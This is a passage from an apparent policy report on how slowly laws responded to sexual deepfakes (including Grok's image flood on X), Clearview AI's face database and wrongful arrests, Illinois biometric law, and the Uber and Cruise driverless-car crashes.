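The new law played a larger part in June 2026, when federal agents seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of politicians, journalists, athletes and other well-known women. Italian police had alerted the Americans, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. The warrant was based on violations of the Act, according to *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey.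 Without the Act, prosecutors would have had no federal offence aimed at forgeries of adults. Experts told Michigan Public, in *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), that other cases are getting harder to prosecute.

The FTC, which enforces the removal duty, wrote to 15 large companies shortly before the duty began on 19 May 2026. The following week, it warned 12 companies that offer nudify tools that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). It said the companies gave victims no way to request the removal of images from their sites. The Act does not prohibit the tools themselves, so a nudify site could address the complaint by adding a removal form. In September the agency was still asking victims to report platforms that missed the deadline (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

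### Free-speech objections

Critics of the Act objected mainly to the removal duty, because it has fewer safeguards than the criminal offence. Someone requesting a removal must sign the request, identify the image, give contact details and state a good-faith belief that the subject did not consent to its publication. The Act sets no penalty for a false request and gives the person who posted the image no right of appeal. Platforms risk a fine if they leave an unlawful image up but are immune from lawsuits if they remove a lawful one in good faith, so the cautious course for them is to remove any image that someone complains about.

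The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that people would use the removal process against lawful pornography and news images. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years for laws against intimate image abuse, supported the criminal offence but feared that people would misuse the process. President Trump gave both groups an example in March 2025, when he told Congress he would use the bill for himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

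Supporters replied that the duty covers only intimate images, so it is hard to use against ordinary criticism, and that delay is especially harmful when thousands of people may copy a nude image within a day. They could also cite copyright law, under which US platforms have removed material on request since 1998. But that statute lets the uploader contest a removal and makes people liable for knowingly false claims. Congress could have added both safeguards to the Take It Down Act without giving platforms more time to act, since an uploader would object only after the image was removed.

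### Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned X at the time. Users could publicly ask Grok's account on X to alter a photograph, and it would post the result. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Other users soon began asking the chatbot to undress women and children in photographs.

In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) of the *New York Times* counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, and reviewed a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that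 Musk had unsuccessfully sued in 2023, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children.

The larger figure uses a broad definition that includes anyone in underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the group also did not look at the original photographs or establish consent. Some of the images may therefore show people who had asked for them. The *Times* estimate is safer to quote, though it is not a count of non-consensual images either. Even a small fraction of that estimate would exceed the 43,000 videos on one of the largest deepfake forums at its peak in 2023.

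X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January, and the following week said it would stop the Grok account from producing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that Grok's separate app and website still made sexual images in private. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

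The Take It Down Act was of limited use in January. It did not require X to remove anything until May. A user who asked Grok for a picture could argue that he had published nothing, because he had not posted it himself. Many of the pictures also fell outside the Act's definition of an intimate image, which requires uncovered genitals or nipples, sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct. Even after May, a woman whom Grok had depicted in a bikini usually had no claim to removal.

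### Britain bans making the images

Sharing sexual deepfakes had been an offence under British law since 31 January 2024. In June 2025 Parliament added an offence of creating or requesting a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. This matched what Grok's users were doing on X, but the new offence was not yet in force. The statute left the start date to a minister, and none had been set seven months later.

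On 12 January 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told Parliament that the offence would come into force "this week", The Independent reported. A justice minister signed the regulations that week, but *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images* (Davies-Jones, 2026) gave the start date as 6 February. Anyone who had requested an image over New Year could not be charged with the new offence. The Law Gazette complained that the government had offered no meaningful justification for the delay and said political hesitation was the most likely reason.

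The media regulator, Ofcom, also had a gap in its powers. It opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act but could not investigate xAI, as the law firm JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images* explains. Parliament dealt with several of these problems in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) lists a 48-hour removal duty like the American one, a duty to stop people re-uploading the same images, and a plan to bring chatbots under the rules on illegal content.

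### Bans on the tools

The Crime and Policing Act also makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a nudification tool. The government had promised this in a strategy on violence against women in December 2025, before the surge on X. The test, according to *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026), is whether a reasonable person would think that someone had made or supplied the tool for generating intimate images. An app advertised for undressing people clearly meets this test. Grok may not, because people also use it to write, search and draw ordinary pictures, so the offence might not cover the product that had caused the most public anger that winter. The Act also did not take effect all at once. In July, SHLA's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), written for housing lawyers, warned that practitioners would have to wait some time before they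 could use the Act's powers.

The European Union's ban is better suited to general-purpose products. It covers systems whose purpose is to make such images and systems that companies sell without reasonable measures to prevent their creation, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of these measures. A chatbot company can therefore break the rule by leaving them out, whatever the product's intended purpose. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

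The ban passed quickly because a suitable bill was already under way. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus amendment, mainly to simplify the AI Act and delay some of its duties. After the Grok episode, members of the European Parliament proposed adding a ban on "nudifier" systems, according to the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators agreed on the ban in May 2026, the amendment entered into force on 27 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December. In Kingdon's terms this was a policy window, but the proposal that was ready had been drafted for another purpose.

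*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the ban, which covers realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or sexually explicit activities without explicit consent. On a strict reading, a picture of a woman in a bikini shows neither. The Commission's guidelines may settle such questions, but it has published only a draft, which is open for comment until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026), and companies have to obey the ban in the meantime.

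The AI Act also places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so it does not apply to a man who runs a downloaded model on his own computer, though member states' criminal law may. A separate 2024 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes by June 2027. The EU has therefore banned the tools before member states must outlaw sharing what they produce.

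A tool ban can also be too broad. Minnesota passed one, and in July 2026 xAI asked a court to strike it down under the First Amendment. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) thinks people should shun both nudify apps and the use of Grok to put people in bathing suits, but he calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and agrees that it is unconstitutional. A law that defines the tool by its purpose, as Britain's does, may miss general-purpose products, while one that defines it by its capabilities risks banning ordinary image editors. The EU's safeguards test avoids both problems in principle, though enforcement will depend on what regulators accept as reasonable.

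### Months from harm to duty

The table measures legislative lag in two ways. The first measure counts from the first known harm. For duties on people who make, share or host images, that is the face-swapped pornography that Motherboard reported on 11 December 2017. For bans on tools, it is DeepNude, reported on 26 June 2019. The second measure, in the last column, counts from the incident that did most to prompt the law or its start date. A dash means that no single incident did. Figures are rounded to the nearest month.

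| Duty | In force | Months since first known harm | Months since prompting incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia: not to share fakes in order to harass | 1 July 2019 | 19 | 19 (Reddit) |
| UK: not to share | 31 January 2024 | 74 | – |
| New Jersey: not to make or share in order to commit another offence | 2 April 2025 | 88 | 17 (Westfield) |
| US: not to publish | 19 May 2025 | 89 | 20 (Aledo) |
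| UK: not to make or request | 6 February 2026 | 98 | 1 (Grok) |
| US: to remove within 48 hours | 19 May 2026 | 101 | 32 (Aledo) |
| UK: not to make or supply tools | Passed 29 April 2026 | 82 (to passage) | – |
| EU: not to supply tools, or systems without safeguards | 2 December 2026 | 89 | 11 (Grok) |

The last column understates how long governments took to act. People had been making sexual deepfakes for eight years when Britain banned making them, and Parliament had already done the legislative work before the one-month period shown in the column.

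The American removal duty took the longest, at 101 months, including the 12 that Congress gave platforms to prepare. If Congress had given them six months, the duty would have begun in November 2025, and X would have had to answer removal requests within 48 hours when Grok's pictures appeared. That would have helped people whom Grok had shown naked or in sexual acts, but not the many it had put in swimwear.

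## Facial recognition: Clearview AI and wrongful arrests

On 9 January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a watch theft he did not commit, because facial recognition software had matched an old photograph of him to a blurred picture of the thief. Nine days later, the *New York Times* revealed that a little-known company, Clearview AI, had copied billions of photographs from the internet so that its customers could search them by face. New rules followed in both cases, but they took more than four years. An Illinois law from 2008, passed after a much smaller scare, has restricted Clearview more than any later law.

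### How a wrong match becomes an arrest

A facial recognition program measures features of the face in a photograph, such as the distance between the eyes and the shape of the jaw, and converts them to a set of numbers called a vector. To identify a suspect, police upload a picture, often a still from a security camera, and the program lists the photographs in its database whose vectors are closest. If the suspect isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent. A bigger database is more likely to include the suspect, but also includes more strangers who look like him.

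Detectives often put the top candidate's picture in a photo line-up with several other people and ask a witness to choose. The program selected the candidate because he resembles the suspect, and the others usually look less like the suspect, so the witness tends to choose the candidate too. The police then appear to have two separate pieces of evidence, although the witness's choice largely repeats the program's match. *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance*, from the Georgia branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), counts at least seven people whom police wrongly arrested in this way.

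Most police forces know that matches are unreliable and tell their officers to treat a match as a lead rather than an identification. *AI Facial Recognition Technology Under Scrutiny in Florida Lawsuit* explains that this instruction may not be enough, because people tend to trust a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it, a habit researchers call automation bias.

### Clearview's database and the unpaid fines

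Clearview, founded in 2017, uses programs to download pictures of faces from public web pages, including those on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. It stores each picture with its vector and a link to its source page. The database held about three billion images when the *New York Times* reported on it, and more than 60 billion by May 2025, according to Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*. The Seventh Circuit, a US appeals court, pointed out in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026) that a search can reveal a stranger's name, relationships, politics and religion because it returns the links as well as the pictures.

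The people in the database had no way to know they were in it. The Austrian privacy group noyb writes that Clearview at first tried to stay out of public view, and that police, Walmart and Bank of America all used its software. Recognition of the problem, the first stage of legislative lag, therefore took about three years and depended on a newspaper's reporting.

European regulators could already act against Clearview under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had been in force since May 2018. It prohibits companies from processing biometric data, such as a face vector, to identify people unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, such as explicit consent. Clearview had not asked anyone for consent. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

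Collecting the fines has been much harder. The French authority gave Clearview two months to stop processing the data of people in France without a legal basis and to delete what it held. The company sent no proof that it had complied, so in April 2023 the authority added a penalty of €5.2 million, according to *Facial recognition* (2023) from the EDPB, the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that Clearview had paid none of it (*France privacy watchdog fines Clearview again*). Clearview called the Dutch decision to fine it "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable", Tech Monitor reported. The company has not challenged the EU decisions in court, and by October 2025 its fines totalled nearly €100 million, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

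Clearview may be right that the fines are unenforceable in practice, because it has no office in the EU and American courts generally decline to collect another country's penalties. In the complaint that Reuters reported, noyb turned to criminal law instead. Austrian law makes some data protection violations a crime, so prosecutors could pursue Clearview's managers personally, which would matter if they travelled to Europe.

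In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner fined Clearview AI £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice. The company challenged the penalty. A tribunal ruled in October 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal reversed most of that ruling two years later, as the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports. The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026.

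British data protection law, like the GDPR from which it derives, covers a foreign company if its work relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the country. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the dispute over whether this covers Clearview. The company denies that it monitors anyone or that its work relates to its customers' monitoring. It argues that even if its work does relate to that monitoring, services to foreign governments are exempt. This argument has some merit, since a British regulator would not normally supervise a foreign police investigation. The campaign group Privacy International answers that such immunity belongs to governments and that a private contractor can't claim it. That answer seems strongest for the collection of the pictures, which Clearview does before any police force has asked about anyone.

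Even if it lost, Clearview would not have to pay yet, because the first tribunal still has to decide whether the company broke the law. Clearview has good reason to continue. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that the company argues an order to delete data could end its business.

Clearview stopped offering its service in Canada in July 2020, while the country's privacy commissioners were still investigating it, but it continued to collect Canadians' pictures. In December 2021 British Columbia's commissioner ordered it to make its best efforts to stop collecting images of residents' faces without consent and to delete those it had. The company said this was impossible because its software takes no account of where a person is. In *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), the Court of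 Appeal for British Columbia upheld the order in February. Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear a further appeal that April, according to the docket in *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026).

The authorities in these cases already had the rules and the staff to act, which removed most of the legislative lag. European regulators issued fines about two years after the newspaper story. But a fine has little effect on a company with no assets in the country to seize, and faster legislation could not have changed that.

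Clearview still has government customers in the United States. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) describes a Bureau of Indian Affairs notice seeking six facial recognition accounts for missing-person investigations. Many people would approve of this use, and it requires the same database.

### The EU's ban on scraping faces

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no rule against building a database like Clearview's. The European Parliament added one during negotiations, and it took effect on 2 February 2025, five years after the exposé. The rule prohibits companies from selling or using AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases" by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. Scraping is untargeted when a program gathers whatever faces it comes across, so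 a search for pictures of one missing child would not count. The maximum fine is the same as the one for breaking the EU's ban on nudification tools.

The ban does little about databases that already exist. A company that finished scraping in January 2025 had built its database before the ban applied. The Act doesn't order it to delete the pictures, and the ban's wording does not clearly forbid searching them. If the company added newly scraped faces in March 2025, the ban could apply to that new conduct. The rule may protect a firm with an old database from competitors, who can no longer build their own in the same way, though that advantage should shrink as the people in the old pictures age.

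Europeans still need the GDPR to get existing pictures deleted. The law treats storing personal data as a form of processing, so a company needs a legal basis for as long as it keeps a face vector, no matter when it created the vector. That is why the French authority could order Clearview in 2022 to delete pictures it had collected years earlier.

The GDPR, the older law, also reaches further abroad than the AI Act. It can apply to a foreign company that monitors the behaviour of people in the EU. Whether the AI Act applies depends mainly on where a company sells or uses its system, or where people use the system's output. Clearview says it has no customers in the EU. If that is true, it could probably continue scraping Europeans' photographs for American police without breaking the AI Act.

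The ban is a fairly narrow fix. It covers Clearview's method of collecting pictures, but a firm could build a similar database by licensing photographs from a social network. It also covers only faces, so it would not stop a company from scraping voices to identify speakers.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit rules

The thief in the Williams case took about $3,800 worth of watches from a Detroit shop in October 2018. The following March, the Michigan State Police ran a still from the shop's security video through a face search, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams. Detroit police included that photograph in a line-up of six, which they showed to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the same video. She chose Williams. Officers arrested him in January 2020 outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

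Any of several ordinary checks, such as asking Williams where he had been that day, might have prevented this. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks. The *New York Times* made it public in June 2020, describing it as perhaps the first known wrongful arrest of its kind in the United States. That month Detroit's police chief said that the software, used alone, would misidentify people about 96% of the time.

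Williams sued the city in 2021, as Robertson, in *Detroit man sues police for wrongfully arresting him based on facial recognition*, reported. He did not need a new AI law, because the US Constitution already forbids arrest without good grounds. Under a settlement in June 2024, the city paid him $300,000, a figure that Humanoid Liability's *AI Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrests* also gives, and accepted new rules for its police:

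- Officers may not arrest anyone solely because of a face search, or because of a line-up that directly followed one.
- Before they put a candidate in a line-up, they need independent evidence linking that person to the crime.
- The department must train its officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- It must also review every case since 2017 in which it used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant.

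A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years. The rule on line-ups is the most useful of these rules, because a line-up can make a bad lead look like evidence, and a general instruction to treat matches as leads doesn't address that problem.

The rules came 53 months after the arrest, and Detroit police repeated the mistake in the meantime. In February 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. They had run a face search and then shown her picture to the victim in a line-up, the sequence the settlement later prohibited.

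The settlement also applies only in Detroit. Police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid in November 2022 on a warrant from Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. He spent six days in jail. The sheriff's office that obtained the warrant was a Clearview customer. In April 2026 the ACLU of Maryland publicised the case of a woman who spent months in jail after a false match.

A Florida lawsuit from June 2026 shows how little a written policy can do by itself. Police in Jacksonville Beach used a false facial recognition match to obtain a warrant for Robert Dillon, although their own policy described face search results as leads. According to the ACLU of Florida, which represents him, police did not tell the judge that the suspect was a regular at the restaurant involved, that Dillon lived five hours away, or that a search of number plate records had found no sign of his car nearby.

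Dillon is one of 15 people in the United States known to have suffered such an arrest, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gave a lower figure of at least nine as of March 2026. Neither count is official, and both are probably too low, since a suspect who pleads guilty may never learn that a face search led police to him. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches the police ran.

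Most of the known victims are Black. In an earlier article, Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, counted seven wrongful arrests, nearly all of them of Black people, and cited studies in which the software misidentified people of colour more often than white people. Dillon is white, and Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that the top-ranked programs now show very small differences between groups in government tests. Better software should reduce false matches, but it won't fix the problem with line-ups, because the wrong people it does return will look even more like the suspect.

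In May 2019, before the Williams and Clearview stories broke, San Francisco became the first major US city to ban its own agencies, including the police, from using facial recognition. This was an anticipatory law, one that legislators pass before the harm it addresses has occurred at any scale. The police were not using the technology at the time, so they gave up little. The ban did not apply to private companies or federal agents, and it did not stop San Francisco officers from asking other police forces to run searches for them. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that they had done so at least five times.

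### The Illinois law that was already there

Pay By Touch, a San Francisco company, let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, including at supermarkets in Illinois. When it went bankrupt in late 2007, its customers risked having their fingerprints sold to pay its debts. Nobody is known to have been harmed, so this was at most a near miss, and few people outside Illinois noticed it. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) became law in October 2008, within a year of the bankruptcy.

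BIPA covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face, for almost any commercial purpose. Legislators could easily have written a narrower rule about payment firms, or about fingerprints in bankruptcies. Under BIPA, a private company must tell people in writing what it is collecting and why, and get their written consent. It may not sell the data. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted deliberately or recklessly.

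Almost nobody used BIPA for seven years, until Illinois residents sued Facebook in 2015 over a feature that recognised people in users' photographs and suggested their names. Facebook argued that the law excludes photographs, but the judge held that it covers scans of face geometry made from them. Facebook eventually paid $650 million, and about 1.6 million people received roughly $400 each. In November 2021 it shut down the feature worldwide and said it would delete more than a billion people's face templates.

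The ACLU sued Clearview under BIPA in May 2020, four months after the exposé. Under a settlement two years later, a court permanently barred the company from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA. The Seventh Circuit notes that Clearview's only customers since then, if not earlier, have been government agencies and their contractors. The settlement also required Clearview to let Illinois residents opt out of searches. When British Columbia's commissioner asked about similar protection for people there, Clearview said it could not provide it and did not explain why.

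In a separate class action, Clearview was too poor to pay a large sum, so lawyers for both sides agreed on a payment equivalent to 23% of the company's equity, due if it was sold or listed on a stock exchange. Each Illinois resident in the class would get ten shares of the settlement, residents of California, New York and Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one. Public Citizen, a consumer group that represented two objectors, argued that people might get nothing while effectively endorsing the business they had sued. The appeals court threw out the deal in July 2026 because nobody from the group getting one share had approved the split, though it found no inherent problem with paying people in equity.

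BIPA does not apply to state and local governments, or to contractors while working for them, so it would not have protected Williams even if he had lived in Chicago.

### Were the claims excessive?

Most BIPA lawsuits have been against employers whose staff clocked in with a fingerprint, rather than against Facebook or Clearview. The plaintiffs usually did not allege that anyone had stolen or misused the prints. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that a plaintiff did not need to show any injury beyond the violation. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), it added that a company broke the law again with every scan. White Castle, a hamburger chain, calculated that it could owe more than $17 billion to 9,500 workers. *A Significant Win for Illinois Businesses*, written by Liljestrand for a law firm that defends companies, calls such damages "annihilative". Consumers also lost out in smaller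 ways. For example, Sony declined to sell its robot dog in Illinois because the dog recognised faces.

The White Castle judges conceded that the result might be harsh and suggested that the legislature look at it again. An August 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery, however many times a company takes the same scan in the same way. For White Castle's 9,500 workers, damages would total $9.5 million if the company was negligent, or up to $47.5 million if it was reckless.

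The amendment did not mention pending lawsuits, and federal trial judges disagreed about whether it applied to them. In *Clay v. Union Pacific* on 1 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit applied the new limit to every case pending when Illinois passed it, despite the usual presumption against retroactive civil laws. McGuireWoods' *Seventh Circuit Delivers Major Win for Businesses* (2026) explains that Illinois applies procedural changes to pending cases and substantive ones only to later conduct, and that its courts class a change in remedies as procedural. The limit therefore reduced what companies that had already broken the law could owe the people whose fingerprints they had taken.

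State courts can disagree, because a federal court does not have the final say on what an Illinois statute means. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* noted after the ruling that Illinois appellate courts had not yet addressed the question.

When companies began collecting faces on a large scale, BIPA was the only American biometric law that ordinary people could use without waiting for an official. Its defenders slightly overstate this when they reply that it was the only American law ready at the time, because Texas has had a biometric law since 2009. Only the Texas attorney general can enforce that law, though, and none sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, until 2022. That case ended in a $1.4 billion settlement, more than twice what Facebook paid in Illinois. Being able to sue under BIPA mattered in the Clearview class action, where residents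 of California, New York and Virginia had to rely on laws about such matters as using someone's likeness for profit. The Seventh Circuit agreed with the trial judge that these claims were "novel and untested" compared with those under BIPA.

The critics are right that the damages in the time-clock cases bore no sensible relation to any harm. But legislators corrected the worst of this 18 months after the White Castle ruling, and they kept the consent rule and the right to sue. The restrictions on Clearview did not depend on the size of those awards, because the ACLU's settlement limited what the company could do and paid no damages to the people in its database.

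## Driverless cars: the Uber death and the Cruise crash

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The state had not required Uber to apply for permission to test its cars. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged an injured woman along a street in San Francisco. Cruise needed permits from California, and the state suspended them 22 days after the crash.

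### The last six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the Tempe crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. It changed its classification several times, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. It predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane, and did not predict that she would be directly in front of the car until 1.2 seconds before impact.

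The car still did not brake hard. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would cause violent stops, so they had programmed a one-second pause to let the software check the hazard again or the human operator take over. No alarm sounded when the pause began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system could no longer avoid the collision. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so the car began to slow gently and hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Volvo had fitted its own emergency braking at the factory, but Uber disabled it whenever the self-driving system was on.

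The last safeguard was the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* says police found she had been watching the television show *The Voice* on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber, which had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely checked video of them. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision, possibly under the influence of drugs, to cross outside a crosswalk.

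### Arizona's rules and the prosecution

A 2015 order from Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, allowed companies to test self-driving cars on public roads as long as someone in the car or elsewhere could direct it if necessary. California had stricter rules, and in December 2016 it revoked the registrations of 16 cars that Uber was testing there without a permit. Uber moved them to Arizona. Ducey issued a second order on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the fatal crash, but its new conditions applied mainly to cars with nobody inside. Uber's cars had an operator, so the company did not have to file anything.

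Federal rules did not require emergency braking, so Uber broke no federal standard by disabling Volvo's system. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards, had only invited developers to submit voluntary reports on their own safety. By late 2019, 16 had done so. California, which required permits, had issued 62 for testing with an operator.

Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after Herzberg's death, and by late May Uber had closed its self-driving operation in the state, METRO Magazine reported. But Arizona did not change its rules. Twenty months after the crash, the NTSB noted that any other company could still test there as Uber had.

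Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, responded more usefully. In July 2018, only four months after the Tempe crash, it published guidance asking companies that test above 25 mph to put two operators in each car or give a single operator extra training. Officials told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced the guidance. Applying for a permit was voluntary, yet all six developers in the state applied, and officials asked each for more information before approving its application. The guidance is a good example of the soft law that Marchant recommends.

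Prosecutors charged only the operator. In March 2019 a county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors needed no new statute to charge her, but the existing offences suited a person who failed to watch the road better than a company that had decided how the car would brake and how many people would monitor it. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death.

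### The federal crash-reporting order

On 29 June 2021, 39 months after Herzberg's death, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The order also covered systems that steer and control speed while a human driver supervises, such as Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot crashes were probably a bigger reason for the order than the Tempe crash. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day of learning about them. Until then, the agency had no systematic way to learn of these crashes and depended heavily on complaints and news reports.

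NHTSA did not need a new law to issue the order, because it already had the power to demand safety information from manufacturers. It could have issued much the same order in 2018, but an existing power saves time only if officials choose to use it, and for three years the agency preferred voluntary guidance.

An agency can also weaken its own order. In 2025, NHTSA extended the one-day deadline to five days.

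### What Cruise left out

In the San Francisco crash, a human driver hit a woman, knocking her into the path of the Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the car pulled over towards the kerb with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise's robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023). She survived with serious injuries.

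Cruise representatives met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed ended with the first stop, and nobody mentioned that the car had moved again. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the whole video at the meeting. A law firm later hired by the company reported that staff had meant to rely on the video to show what had happened, but that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it. Even on this account, Cruise's staff knew about the most serious part of the crash and did not tell the regulator.

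On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) says the department can suspend permits immediately when there is an unreasonable risk to public safety. The two main grounds under its regulations, according to CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis*, were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. KQED also reported that Cruise's failure to disclose full details was a reason for the suspension. Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

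Arizona's governor had acted even faster against Uber, so speed alone does not show that a permit system is better. The advantage of a permit system is that the regulator can set conditions before a crash and demand information afterwards. California had already used some of this power in August 2023, when the DMV halved Cruise's fleet of 300 after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023).

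How strict permits are also depends on the officials who issue them. A second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, controls paid rides. On 10 August 2023 it allowed Cruise and its competitor Waymo to charge passengers at any hour throughout San Francisco. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) says the city had asked the commission to impose safety requirements before any expansion.

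The fines were small. Cruise paid the commission $112,500 and NHTSA $1.5 million. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Both federal penalties were for crash reports that left out the dragging. NHTSA's order, issued after the Uber crash, had made such reports compulsory. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. Within days it stopped driverless operations across the United States, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its taxi business.

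The case also exposes the main weakness of a permit system, which is that regulators depend on companies to tell them the truth. Eleven of the 22 days passed before the DMV had the full video. It found out about the dragging because a victim was badly injured, the police were investigating and a second agency was asking questions. If a car narrowly misses someone and nobody is hurt, the company may have the only record. Penalties for false reports help, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 makes it a crime to withhold certain safety information, but officials still need a reason to suspect that a report is incomplete.

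### California's AB 1777

Assembly Member Phil Ting introduced the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) on 3 January 2024, three months after the Cruise crash. The bill became law on 27 September, and its main duties began 21 months later, on 1 July 2026. That was 33 months after the crash, whereas the suspension had taken 22 days.

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver. A law that would let them issue a notice to the company had been enacted a year earlier but had not yet taken effect.

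The bill dealt mostly with everyday problems between driverless cars and the emergency services. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 1777* (2024) summarises a draft that would have required companies to run an emergency phone line and either let officials move a car or move it for them. The DMV wrote revised rules to carry out the final law, which *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* describes. The table combines the statute and the rules, using details from the legislation tracker Plural Policy, the trucking magazine Land Line, Particle's *California Will Let Police Ticket Driverless Cars Starting July 1* and the law firm West Coast Trial Lawyers.

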